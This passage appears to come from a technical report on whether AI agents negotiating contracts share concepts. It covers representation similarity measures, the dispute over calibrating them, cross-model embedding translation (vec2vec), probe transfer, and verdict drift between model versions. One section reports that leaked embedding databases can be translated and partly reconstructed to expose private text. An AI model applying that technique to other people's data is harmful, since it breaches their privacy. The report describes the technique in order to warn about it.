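If two readings of a term give the same verdict in every possible case, a checker that relies on those verdicts will pay the same amount under both. For example, a seller that thinks of its goods as collections of undetached parts owes the buyer nothing extra. The parties can ignore such differences as long as the contract depends only on the verdicts.

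Contracts often require more than agreement on yes-or-no cases, because they count things. Suppose a carrier charges 12 EUR per delivery and brings one order in three boxes. Both agents answer "yes" when asked whether there has been a delivery, and they agree on every past order too. But the carrier's agent counts each box as a delivery and bills 36 EUR, while the buyer's agent expects to pay 12. Two agents that use the same language and already agree on its words for numbers and sameness can settle this by asking "how many?". Quine's linguist could not, because the meanings of the local words for these were also in doubt. Any term that is priced per unit therefore needs a test in which both agents count, as well as the usual yes-or-no cases.

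Two rules can match on every case tried so far and differ on others, as "plus" and "quus" do, and that difference can cost money at any time. More tests and inspection of the models' internals make such a loss less likely, but no finite set of tests rules it out. The contract can limit the loss by defining the range of cases that the tests covered, such as orders of up to 500 units from the three usual carriers, and sending anything outside that range to an appointed judge before any money moves.

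The agents may disagree about what is "suitable for a family" even in ordinary cases, without either being mistaken. More testing would measure the disagreement but not resolve it. The parties have to either replace the phrase with conditions they can check, such as a quiet street and a room for four, or accept the decision of someone they chose in advance.

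## Whether independently trained models form the same concepts

Two agents' agreement on tested cases is more likely to extend to untested ones if their models reach verdicts through the same concepts. The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which one model must be able to express another's concept, but only experiments can show how similar real models are. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2024, and in 2026 they began to disagree about what the results mean.

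### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and a sentence are like two shadows of the same event, and a model that learns enough from either photographs or sentences should relate events to each other in the same way.

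"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for representational convergence, the tendency of separately trained models to represent the same inputs in similar ways. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general-purpose models have fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which rules out many of the more complicated ones that a large model could otherwise learn.

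The team also compared 78 existing image models. Those that solved more tasks in a standard test had embeddings more similar to one another. The team then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its embeddings of the captions matched the image models' embeddings of the pictures.

For one kind of training, Huh and colleagues work out why this could happen. Some models learn by judging whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together. The ideal model of this kind gives them a similarity of

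log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If trucks and warehouses appear together four times as often as chance would produce, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, whether the model learned from photographs or from captions. The argument assumes that each photograph and each caption captures everything about its event. Real ones don't, and the researchers concede that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Words such as "owed" and "suitable" are just as hard to photograph. Two language models at least both learn from text, but they may have read different texts.

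### Two ways to measure similarity

Researchers compare models by how each one relates the same inputs to one another. Each model uses its own coordinates, so comparing embeddings from two models number by number is meaningless.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each model that holds the similarity of every pair of inputs. After subtracting the averages from the tables *K_A* and *K_B*, it computes

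CKA = ⟨*K_A*, *K_B*⟩ / (‖*K_A*‖ × ‖*K_B*‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Every pair of inputs affects the score, so CKA is a global measure.

Mutual nearest neighbors (mKNN) is a local measure. For each input *i*, it finds the *k* inputs closest to *i* in each model, which gives two sets *N_A*(*i*) and *N_B*(*i*). With *n* inputs, the score is

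mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N_A*(*i*) ∩ *N_B*(*i*)| / *k*.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose instead that each model places six stages of an order on a line, and that *k* = 2:

| Stage | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 0 | 0 | truck, depot | truck, depot | 2 |
| On the truck | 2 | 2 | depot, packed | packed, depot | 2 |
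| At the carrier's depot | 3 | 6 | truck, packed | unloaded, signed for | 0 |
| Unloaded | 7 | 7 | signed for, inspected | depot, signed for | 1 |
| Signed for | 8 | 9 | unloaded, inspected | unloaded, depot | 1 |
| Inspected | 10 | 13 | signed for, unloaded | signed for, unloaded | 2 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbors, so mKNN is 0.67, compared with 2/5, or 0.40, expected by chance. A groups the depot with the truck, while B groups it with the warehouse. This difference could decide whether an escrow pays, but it has little effect on the global score, CKA, which is 0.92 for the same positions.

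The highest mKNN score that Huh and colleagues found between language and image models was 0.16, with *k* = 10. This means that, on average, the models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

### The dispute over calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that large models can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their embeddings have more dimensions. By a formula in Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Plato to Aristotle*, two unrelated sets of embeddings with an effective dimension of 200 each have an average CKA of 200/1,023, or about 0.20, on 1,024 inputs. The corresponding chance score for mKNN with *k* = 10 is below 0.01. The other reason is that large models have more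 layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero. If that score is 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

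They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues reply that calibration can itself remove the trend. They measured how consistently CKA rose with size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rose and −1 that it always fell:

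| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibration threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score. In the first three families, the chance score grew at least as fast as the real score, so subtracting it removed or reversed the trend. In Pythia, the real score grew about four times as fast as the chance score, and the trend survived. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead of the best match, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

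The evidence is also thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA came in only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. A different way of normalizing the embeddings reversed BLOOMZ's trend at a fixed layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN, so even the trend in neighbors depends on technical choices.

The number of inputs also affects mKNN. When Shi and colleagues increased the number from 256 to 16,384, the typical mKNN between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, because matching ten neighbors out of 16,384 is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 256. The score barely fell for pairs of small language models that differed only in their random starting point. Two agents' models usually fit between these two cases, since both learn from text but come from different companies.

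### Which cases are related, and how closely

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how far apart they are. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure links all inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total length for each model, then counts the links that the two networks share. This score rose with capability much as mKNN did.

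They then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbor according to how much the two models differed on its length. When a difference of about 10% cut the weight to 37%, local agreement fell to 39% of its original level and global agreement to 35%. When a difference of 1% cut the weight that much, local agreement fell to 5.8% of its original level and global agreement to 5.5%. Stricter tests always give lower scores, but agreement also rose less with capability, so better models did not agree much more on distances.

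Shi and colleagues point out that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the new global measure mostly repeats the local one. Both papers still support the narrower finding that models agree more on which cases resemble each other than on how strongly. A contract that only groups cases needs agreement on which cases are alike, while one that requires a rating of at least 7 needs agreement on the strength of the resemblance.

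### Similar embeddings and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Untrained models, whose parameters were still random, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The neighbor measure was also higher for untrained models, 0.592 against 0.435, which chance cannot explain. Even a random network processes the words it is given, so prompts with similar wording probably end up close together in both models being compared. Some of the similarity between trained models may likewise come from the input and the shared design.

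The researchers also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models represented the question similarly but diverged in the layers that turn it into an answer, such as a verdict on whether something was "delivered".

Similarity was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). These are raw CKA scores, so the correction by Gröger and colleagues could change them, and part of the gap could come from comparing different numbers of problems. Still, the figures provide no evidence that a high score predicts agreement.

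Training on a common task can make models more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained programs to predict how five simulated environments change after an action. The programs had the same design but received their images through different vision systems. Those with vision systems based on transformers, the design behind most language models, grew more alike in most environments. The one with an older, convolutional vision system remained different. It also performed worst in four of the five environments, so either its design or its weaker ability could explain the difference.

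### What a shared pattern represents

Even if two models had identical patterns, that would not settle what the patterns represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. The correlation between the state and the animals is consistent with both interpretations.

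Both agents' models may have a pattern that is active whenever an order is complete. If every order they have processed had both a signed receipt and goods in the warehouse, the pattern in each model could represent either one, and comparing the models on those orders cannot show which.

Landau and Keren draw on theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. They recommend looking beyond similarity to what a model uses a pattern for, as the experiment with the board game Othello did. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different sources align, but objects to the idea that they converge on reality, because the world is not a representation and so representations cannot come to resemble it in the way they come to resemble each other.

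### Features that several models share

Researchers can also look for single concepts using a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. But two autoencoders trained separately, even on the same data, can learn different dictionaries, and researchers can match only some of the features between them.

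*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one dictionary for four small language models from different families. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation in their activations as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected separately for each model, a feature's strength in one model correlated with its strength in the others 1.8 times as closely as it did for features matched after training. For features that had clear labels, the labels carried over between models.

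This is good evidence that one set of features can describe several models, but the training procedure rewarded the models' encoders for using the same features. The researchers conclude only that a shared dictionary of features can be learned for the models they tested.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) measures how many features models share on a given text, using a dictionary of 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. For any two models, the features active in both made up about 60% of those active in either, or roughly 24 of each model's 32, so about a quarter of each model's active features had no match. The overlap was the same for a model added after the dictionary was finished. One shared feature responds to cardinal numbers and another to nationalities. Such everyday categories are easier to share than a term like "reasonable notice".

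Models' concepts can also resemble each other only because the words for them appear in the same texts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts on related topics clustered together in three of four models, while synonyms with different wording did so in only one. "Delivered", "shipped" and "warehouse" would be close together in almost any model, whichever of the two events "delivered" meant.

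Independently trained models probably agree less on the meaning of rare words, such as "demurrage" (the charge for keeping a ship or container too long), than on common ones, such as "hotel". Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found this pattern in English words when they compared language models with models built to produce text embeddings. Their results suggest that the noise in an embedding is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so if a word is 100 times rarer, its embedding would be about 10 times noisier.

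### Verdicts on vague and evaluative words

Whether models give the same verdicts matters most for a contract. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. "Delivered" is ambiguous because it can mean picked up or unloaded, and a definition can settle which. "Harmful" can remain vague even when it is defined.

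Models agree fairly often on narrow comparisons. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers and also compare the answers on individual qualities, such as specificity. Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities. In one example, all 19 models found the same answer more specific but disagreed about which was better overall. Replacing "the better offer" with named qualities should therefore reduce conflict, but disagreement on about one quality in seven is still far above a 5% limit.

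The concept "safe" is harder for models to share. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four models from different companies and found that pairs of them agreed on 63% to 88% of items. Several were their makers' smaller models, and larger ones may agree more often. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a 74% overlap on safety for one kind of harmful request in English, but a score of −0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures are compatible because two judges that each called 85% of answers safe at random would agree 74.5% of the time.

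*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models turned words for probability into numbers much as people do, but shifted the numbers according to what they already believed about the statement. Two agents could therefore read "a delay is unlikely" as different probabilities if only one of them expects the carrier to be late.

Some disagreements between models come from ambiguity in the text. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared different models' formal versions of ten legal provisions and looked for cases that the versions decided differently. Eight leading models split evenly on a ban on using biometric data to infer people's race. They disagreed about the scope of an exception for law enforcement, which the European Commission and civil-society groups also read differently. A better model would not remove that conflict, although another disagreement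 in the study came from a plain error in one model's version.

### The same ranking with different cut-offs

Suppose two agents give every shipment identical risk scores between 0 and 1, and their contract requires insurance for "high" risk. One agent labels scores above 0.6 as high, and the other uses 0.7 as its threshold. The similarity measures CKA and mKNN would both be 1 on these scores, but the agents would disagree about every shipment scored between 0.6 and 0.7. That is 10% of shipments if the scores are evenly spread, and more if they cluster in that range.

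Writing a single cut-off into the contract helps only if both agents use the same scale. Suppose the second agent's score is always the square of the first's. The agents rank all shipments identically, but with a cut-off of 0.65, the first labels a shipment "high" when its own score exceeds 0.65, while the second does so only when the first agent's score exceeds √0.65, or about 0.81. If the first agent's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two agents disagree on about 16% of shipments.

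Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, two learners with different training goals come to rank all distances between inputs in the same order but still differ on the distances themselves. In simulations with about 17 billion examples per learner, 94 of 96 pairs ranked the distances among eight test inputs in the same order. More data did not close the gap between their actual distances. In the pairs of real language and image models that the researchers tested, a difference of scale explained almost none of the mismatch, so those models also disagreed about the order.

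Language models acting as judges can agree closely on rankings. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four of them ranked AI models on legal tasks, and any two judges put about 96% of model pairs in the same order on average. That figure would not change if one judge scored every answer two points higher than the others did, but the judges would then disagree about which answers met a pass mark of 7.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether four models agree on which rules a program can check mechanically. The same question arises when someone decides which clauses to give the checker. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with scores from 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance. On 231 conditions from regulatory texts, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the paper reports that "what differs is where each draws the line". Slightly rewording a condition made Claude Opus reverse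 its verdict on 33% of borderline cases, compared with 5% of clear ones.

### What a drafter can infer from similar models

A high similarity score does not show how often two models will contradict each other, so it cannot replace a test of the terms. In the insurance example, testing 59 randomly chosen shipments would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that none of them come from the disputed 10% is 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.2%.

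Similarity between models is more useful for deciding where to test. If both models seem to have a feature for a concept, the parties can reasonably expect a short definition and a few examples to be enough for the models to use a word for it in the same way. They can save most of their test cases for rare technical terms, evaluative words and terms with a cut-off.

If a test shows that two agents rank cases alike, the parties can define a threshold with an example case instead of a number. "High risk" could mean at least as risky as a particular shipment that the contract describes in full. Agents with identical rankings would give identical verdicts, even if they score risk on different scales. Because real rankings match only approximately, the contract could send cases close to that shipment to the appointed judge.

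Similar models can also make the same mistakes. Usama and Chang found higher similarity on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people. The models agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with each other on general quality, but only 58% and 66% as closely on two more subjective standards. Two agents could therefore pass every test on "suitable for a family" and both choose hotels that the family would reject. To catch this, the people the agents act for have to judge some of the test cases themselves.

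## Translating between the internal representations of two models

A high similarity score shows that two models arrange the same inputs in much the same way, but it doesn't show which point in one model corresponds to which point in the other. A translator supplies that correspondence by converting one model's embedding of a text into the embedding the other model would have given it. If both models can process the same few thousand texts, ordinary regression is enough to fit a translator. Since 2025, researchers have also built translators without shared texts, but this is harder and the results are less dependable.

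### Shared examples as landmarks

With shared examples, two agents can compare embeddings even without a translator. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a method called relative representations. Both sides pick the same *k* example texts, called anchors, and replace the embedding *E*(*z*) of any text *z* with a list of its similarities to them:

*r*(*z*) = [cos(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*E*(*z*), *E*(*a_k*))]

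Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The models use different coordinates, but if both place texts at roughly the same angles to one another, their lists will nearly match.

The anchors for "delivered" could be "the goods are on the truck" and "the goods are in the warehouse". If "delivered" is closer to the first anchor in the seller's model and closer to the second in the buyer's, the agents have a reason to ask each other what they mean.

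### Word translation without a dictionary

Translation without shared examples began with human languages. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word embeddings learned separately from two languages have similar layouts, and used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between them. A few years later, researchers managed this without a dictionary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes how they adjusted one language's embeddings until a second program, the discriminator, could no longer tell them from the other language's. Another method, VecMap, matches words whose similarities to the rest of their own vocabulary follow the same pattern.

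Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, cite a comparison in which MUSE, the best-known adversarial method, failed on about 54% of language pairs, while VecMap succeeded on all of them. Their own experiments, which used VecMap inside a full translation system, show that it could fail too. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100:

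| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| The same UN documents in both languages, with the pairing hidden | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, web pages in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Using web pages on both sides worked fairly well (22.4 for French and 13.8 for Russian), so the mismatch between the sources caused the poor results. Chance also affected the results. In ten attempts at matching French and English words from mismatched sources, five got less than 0.1% right and five got more than 15%. A seller's shipping messages and a buyer's warehouse records are also different kinds of text, so a translator trained on them could fail in the same way.

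### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea from words to whole passages with a method called vec2vec. It connects two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single embedding. The researchers took two sets of a million short passages from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets, and ran one set through each encoder. Let *x* be an embedding from encoder 1 and *y* one from encoder 2. The translation goes through three networks:

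1. An input adapter, in₁ or in₂, converts an encoder's embeddings into a common format.
2. A network *T*, which both encoders share, turns the result into a point in a shared space.
3. An output adapter, out₁ or out₂, converts that point into either encoder's format.

Translating in each direction therefore means computing

*F*₁(*x*) = out₂(*T*(in₁(*x*))) and *F*₂(*y*) = out₁(*T*(in₂(*y*))).

An embedding can also go into the shared space and back to its own encoder's format, which gives *R*₁(*x*) = out₁(*T*(in₁(*x*))) and *R*₂(*y*) = out₂(*T*(in₂(*y*))).

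Training uses four losses, which are measures of error. In the formulas, "mean" is the average over a batch of *n* embeddings.

- *Adversarial loss.* A discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an embedding is a real one from encoder 2. Training adjusts *D* to make mean log *D*(*y*) + mean log(1 − *D*(*F*₁(*x*))) large, and the translator to make it small, so translations come to look like real embeddings. Similar terms cover the other direction and the shared space.
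- *Reconstruction loss.* An embedding that goes into the shared space and back should not change: mean ‖*R*₁(*x*) − *x*‖² + mean ‖*R*₂(*y*) − *y*‖².
- *Cycle-consistency loss.* An embedding translated into the other encoder's space and back should not change either: mean ‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖² + mean ‖*F*₁(*F*₂(*y*)) − *y*‖².
- *Distance-preserving loss.* Translated embeddings should be about as similar to each other as real ones in the same space: (1/*n*²) Σ [(*x_i*·*x_j* − *F*₂(*y_i*)·*F*₂(*y_j*))² + (*y_i*·*y_j* − *F*₁(*x_i*)·*F*₁(*x_j*))²], summed over all *i* and *j*. The two batches come from unrelated texts, so this term compares typical similarities, not the same two texts in both spaces.

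The translator minimizes the adversarial loss plus a weighted sum of the other three. For one pair of encoders, GTE and GTR, the full method ranked the right match first among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. Without the cycle-consistency loss or the distance-preserving loss, the figure was 0%.

### Why a perfect round trip can still be wrong

Cycle consistency checks only that the second translation undoes the first. Suppose both models place the stages of an order on a line, with "packed" at −1, "on the truck" at 0 and "unloaded" at 1, and the translator flips the sign of every number in both directions. The first translation turns "packed" into "unloaded" and the second turns it back into "packed", so the check passes even though the translation is wrong.

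The other losses may not catch the error. Flipping the line leaves all distances unchanged. If a third of the records are at each stage, the translated records also look exactly like real ones, and all four losses are as low as they would be for the correct translation. But if half the records are "packed" and only a sixth are "unloaded", the discriminator can detect the flip.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that, in general, distances and frequencies determine the correct translation if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the points preserves both. They also prove that exact symmetry is rare, because an arbitrarily small change in the frequencies can break it. But their proof uses a distance derived from the data. Symmetry is a more serious problem for ordinary distances between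 embeddings, because many encoders learn with a loss that spreads their embeddings evenly over a sphere, and an evenly covered sphere looks the same after any rotation. With limited samples, nearly symmetric data could probably mislead a translator too.

### High similarity and lost distinctions

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on every pair of five text encoders: Granite, GTR, GTE, Stella and E5. On new passages from the collection it had trained on, the right match among 8,192 candidates ranked first in 82% to 100% of cases. GTE, Stella and E5 share an underlying design, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Translation mattered more between encoders of different designs, where untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

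The translator for Granite to GTE shows what happened on other kinds of text:

| Test text | Candidates | Average cosine similarity to the right embedding | Right match ranked first | Average rank of the right match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.85 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Medical notes | 8,192 | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |

The average similarity is the same for tweets and medical notes, but the translator nearly always found the right tweet and seldom found the right note. The tweet test was easier because it had fewer candidates. But the Wikipedia test had as many candidates as the medical one, so the number of candidates does not explain the drop on medical notes.

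A better explanation is that embeddings of similar texts have a large part in common. If all embeddings have length 1 and their average has length *m*, a translator that returned the average direction for every text would score a mean cosine similarity of exactly *m*. On the medical notes, a comparison method that returned weighted averages of the GTE embeddings scored 0.92, higher than vec2vec, but ranked the right note first in 0% of cases. Its average rank for the right note was 3,808, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing.

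Contract records resemble the medical notes in this respect. Two snapshots of an order may differ only in whether the truck has arrived, and a translator can confuse them and still have a high average similarity. Agents that test a translator should check whether it preserves the differences that payment depends on.

### How much data it takes and when it fails

Jha and colleagues retrained the GTE-to-GTR translator with fewer GTE embeddings while keeping a million from GTR. It ranked the right match first 1% of the time with 10,000 GTE embeddings, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with 500,000, the same as with a million. Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor and often failed. Within a fixed training time, only 3 of 15 runs for encoders of different designs reached 80%, compared with 14 of 15 for encoders of related designs. The published results come from the best of several runs.

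Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced adversarial training with a simpler procedure that finds a linear map, close to a rotation. The program sorts each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, then looks for the pairing π of clusters that maximizes

Σ *S*₁(*i*, *j*) × *S*₂(π(*i*), π(*j*)),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the similarities between clusters within each space. The matched cluster centers then act as anchors for relative representations. These give a rough pairing of passages, from which the program calculates a first map and refines it. The procedure needed 60,000 sentences, including those held back for testing, and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It ranked the right match first in 96% to 100% of cases. GTR and GTE needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then some runs reached only about 90%.

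*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026) reran both methods on ten pairs of text encoders and averaged over several runs. Vec2vec stayed at or near chance on five pairs, while mini-vec2vec was almost perfect on average. The paper's own method, a relative of mini-vec2vec, was almost perfect on every pair. It was much less precise between image and text models, where it matched broad categories but often missed details. How well it worked depended strongly on how similar the two models' embeddings were, as measured by CKA. But computing CKA requires embeddings of the same items from both models, so nobody can reliably predict success from unpaired data.

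Researchers disagree about whether a good result can be recognized without known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues argue that no signal identifies the good run. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, restarted their method 50 times and kept the map with the best geometric fit. For two image classifiers trained on the same handwritten digits, this gave 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.8% using 1,024 known pairs. They still often needed known pairs for word embeddings and for CLIP, a model of images and text. A good fit is useful evidence, but the flipped line shows it cannot be conclusive.

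Two agents that want to cooperate can avoid most of this difficulty, because both can process the same texts and so produce matched pairs of embeddings. Even a few pairs can help. Schnaus and colleagues used their translator to generate pictures from captions. With one text encoder, the pictures matched 44% of the tested details when the translator used no pairs and 63% when it used ten. The agents can also hold back some pairs to check how often a translated embedding is matched to the correct one.

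### Translation between language models

An agent's verdicts normally come from a language model, not a text encoder. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps between the final hidden states of language models, the numbers a model computes just before it chooses the next word. They used 4,000 shared examples for each pair of models, then fed one model's translated states into the other's output layer.

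Passing one model's internal states through another model's output layer produced readable text for some of the 34 pairs tested. It worked for larger models if their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces, mostly cut it in the same places. The pieces matched in at least 67% of positions for the successful pairs and at most 24% for the failed pairs. Pairs also did poorly if the model supplying the states had fewer than four billion parameters. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 by itself and 68 through Llama3-8B's output layer. Llama3-8B scored 58 by itself and 48 through Qwen2.5-7B's output layer.

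Classifiers also carried over well between embedding models. A classifier trained on one model's embeddings lost between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when applied to another model's translated embeddings. Fitting the map on unrelated text led to larger losses. Classifiers then sorted news by topic with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 92% to 93% for a classifier trained directly on the news data. Agents should therefore fit their map on texts like those in the contract.

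The language-model maps worked only in the last one or two layers, which Gorbett and Jana interpret as a property of the models' outputs "rather than evidence of shared reasoning". The test may partly explain this result, because an output layer is trained to read final states and might be unable to read an early layer even if the translation were perfect. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports better results with probes. A probe trained on one small model and transferred to a slightly larger one without retraining was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. But the two models belong to the same family, so this was an easier case.

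### What a translator can prove about a disputed term

Suppose the buyer wants to know whether the seller's model distinguishes goods on the truck from goods in the warehouse. The agents could proceed as follows:

1. Both models process several thousand neutral texts, and a program fits a map from the seller's hidden states to the buyer's, *h*_buyer ≈ *M* *h*_seller + *b*.
2. The buyer trains a probe *w* on its own model, so that *w*·*h*_buyer is high when the goods have been unloaded.
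3. The program converts the probe for use on the seller's model. Since *w*·(*M* *h*_seller + *b*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_seller + *w*·*b*, the converted probe is *M*ᵀ*w*, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with rows and columns swapped.
4. The seller's model processes new orders, some of them on the truck, and the converted probe scores its hidden states.

If the scores separate the two groups, the seller's model represents the difference in a form the buyer's probe can read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which uses the same conversion rule, notes that such a transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two models' representations are identical. If the scores do not separate the groups, the seller's model may lack the distinction, or the map may be poor. Running the same test on an undisputed term, such as "paid", would help distinguish between these explanations.

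Even a successful test would not settle what the seller means by "delivered", because a model can represent the difference and still use the same word for both cases. A vec2vec translation between text encoders is even weaker evidence about the agents, because the encoders may play no part in their decisions.

The contract depends on verdicts, which the parties can get directly by asking both agents about the same orders. A translator is more useful for choosing which orders to ask about. If the converted probe scores an order as not yet unloaded and the seller's agent calls it "delivered", that order belongs in the test. This works only if the seller can provide its model's hidden states.

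### What shared embeddings reveal

Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec partly to show a security risk. Someone who obtains a database of embeddings, without the documents or the encoder, can translate the embeddings into the space of a familiar encoder and then use existing tools to reconstruct some of the text. They need only a rough idea of what the documents are, such as English emails. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions, depending on the pair of encoders, revealed something about the original. The judge counted any leak, however small. The reconstructions were rough, but some contained names and financial details.

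Agents should treat the embedding of a private document like the document itself. They can use invented orders, which reveal nothing about real customers, to compare how their models represent "delivered".

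## Keeping agreed terms stable when models are updated

A certificate, like a mapping or a translator, describes two agents as they were when they were tested. Drift is a change over time in how an agent applies a term, and it can happen even if the contract's wording stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model behind the travel contract's appointed judge, and the new model scores most hotels one point lower, fewer hotels will reach the required 7. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), or long dealings between two agents could have a similar effect.

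### How far verdicts move between versions

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed within months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes measurable shifts in the two models' accuracy, formatting and safety behavior. Those models are no longer current, but model versions still differ.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 5.5, from September, reviewed the same 183 randomly chosen papers. The share on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5. It was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 60 papers. In a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human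 reviews were on the accept side. Rerunning either Opus version changed only one verdict, so chance explains little of the gap.

A more explicit instruction did not help. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 went up to 92% and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. Replacing the long system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6 to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings, so the same edit can affect one version and not the next. OpenAI's models varied less, staying between 0% and 29% in every generation.

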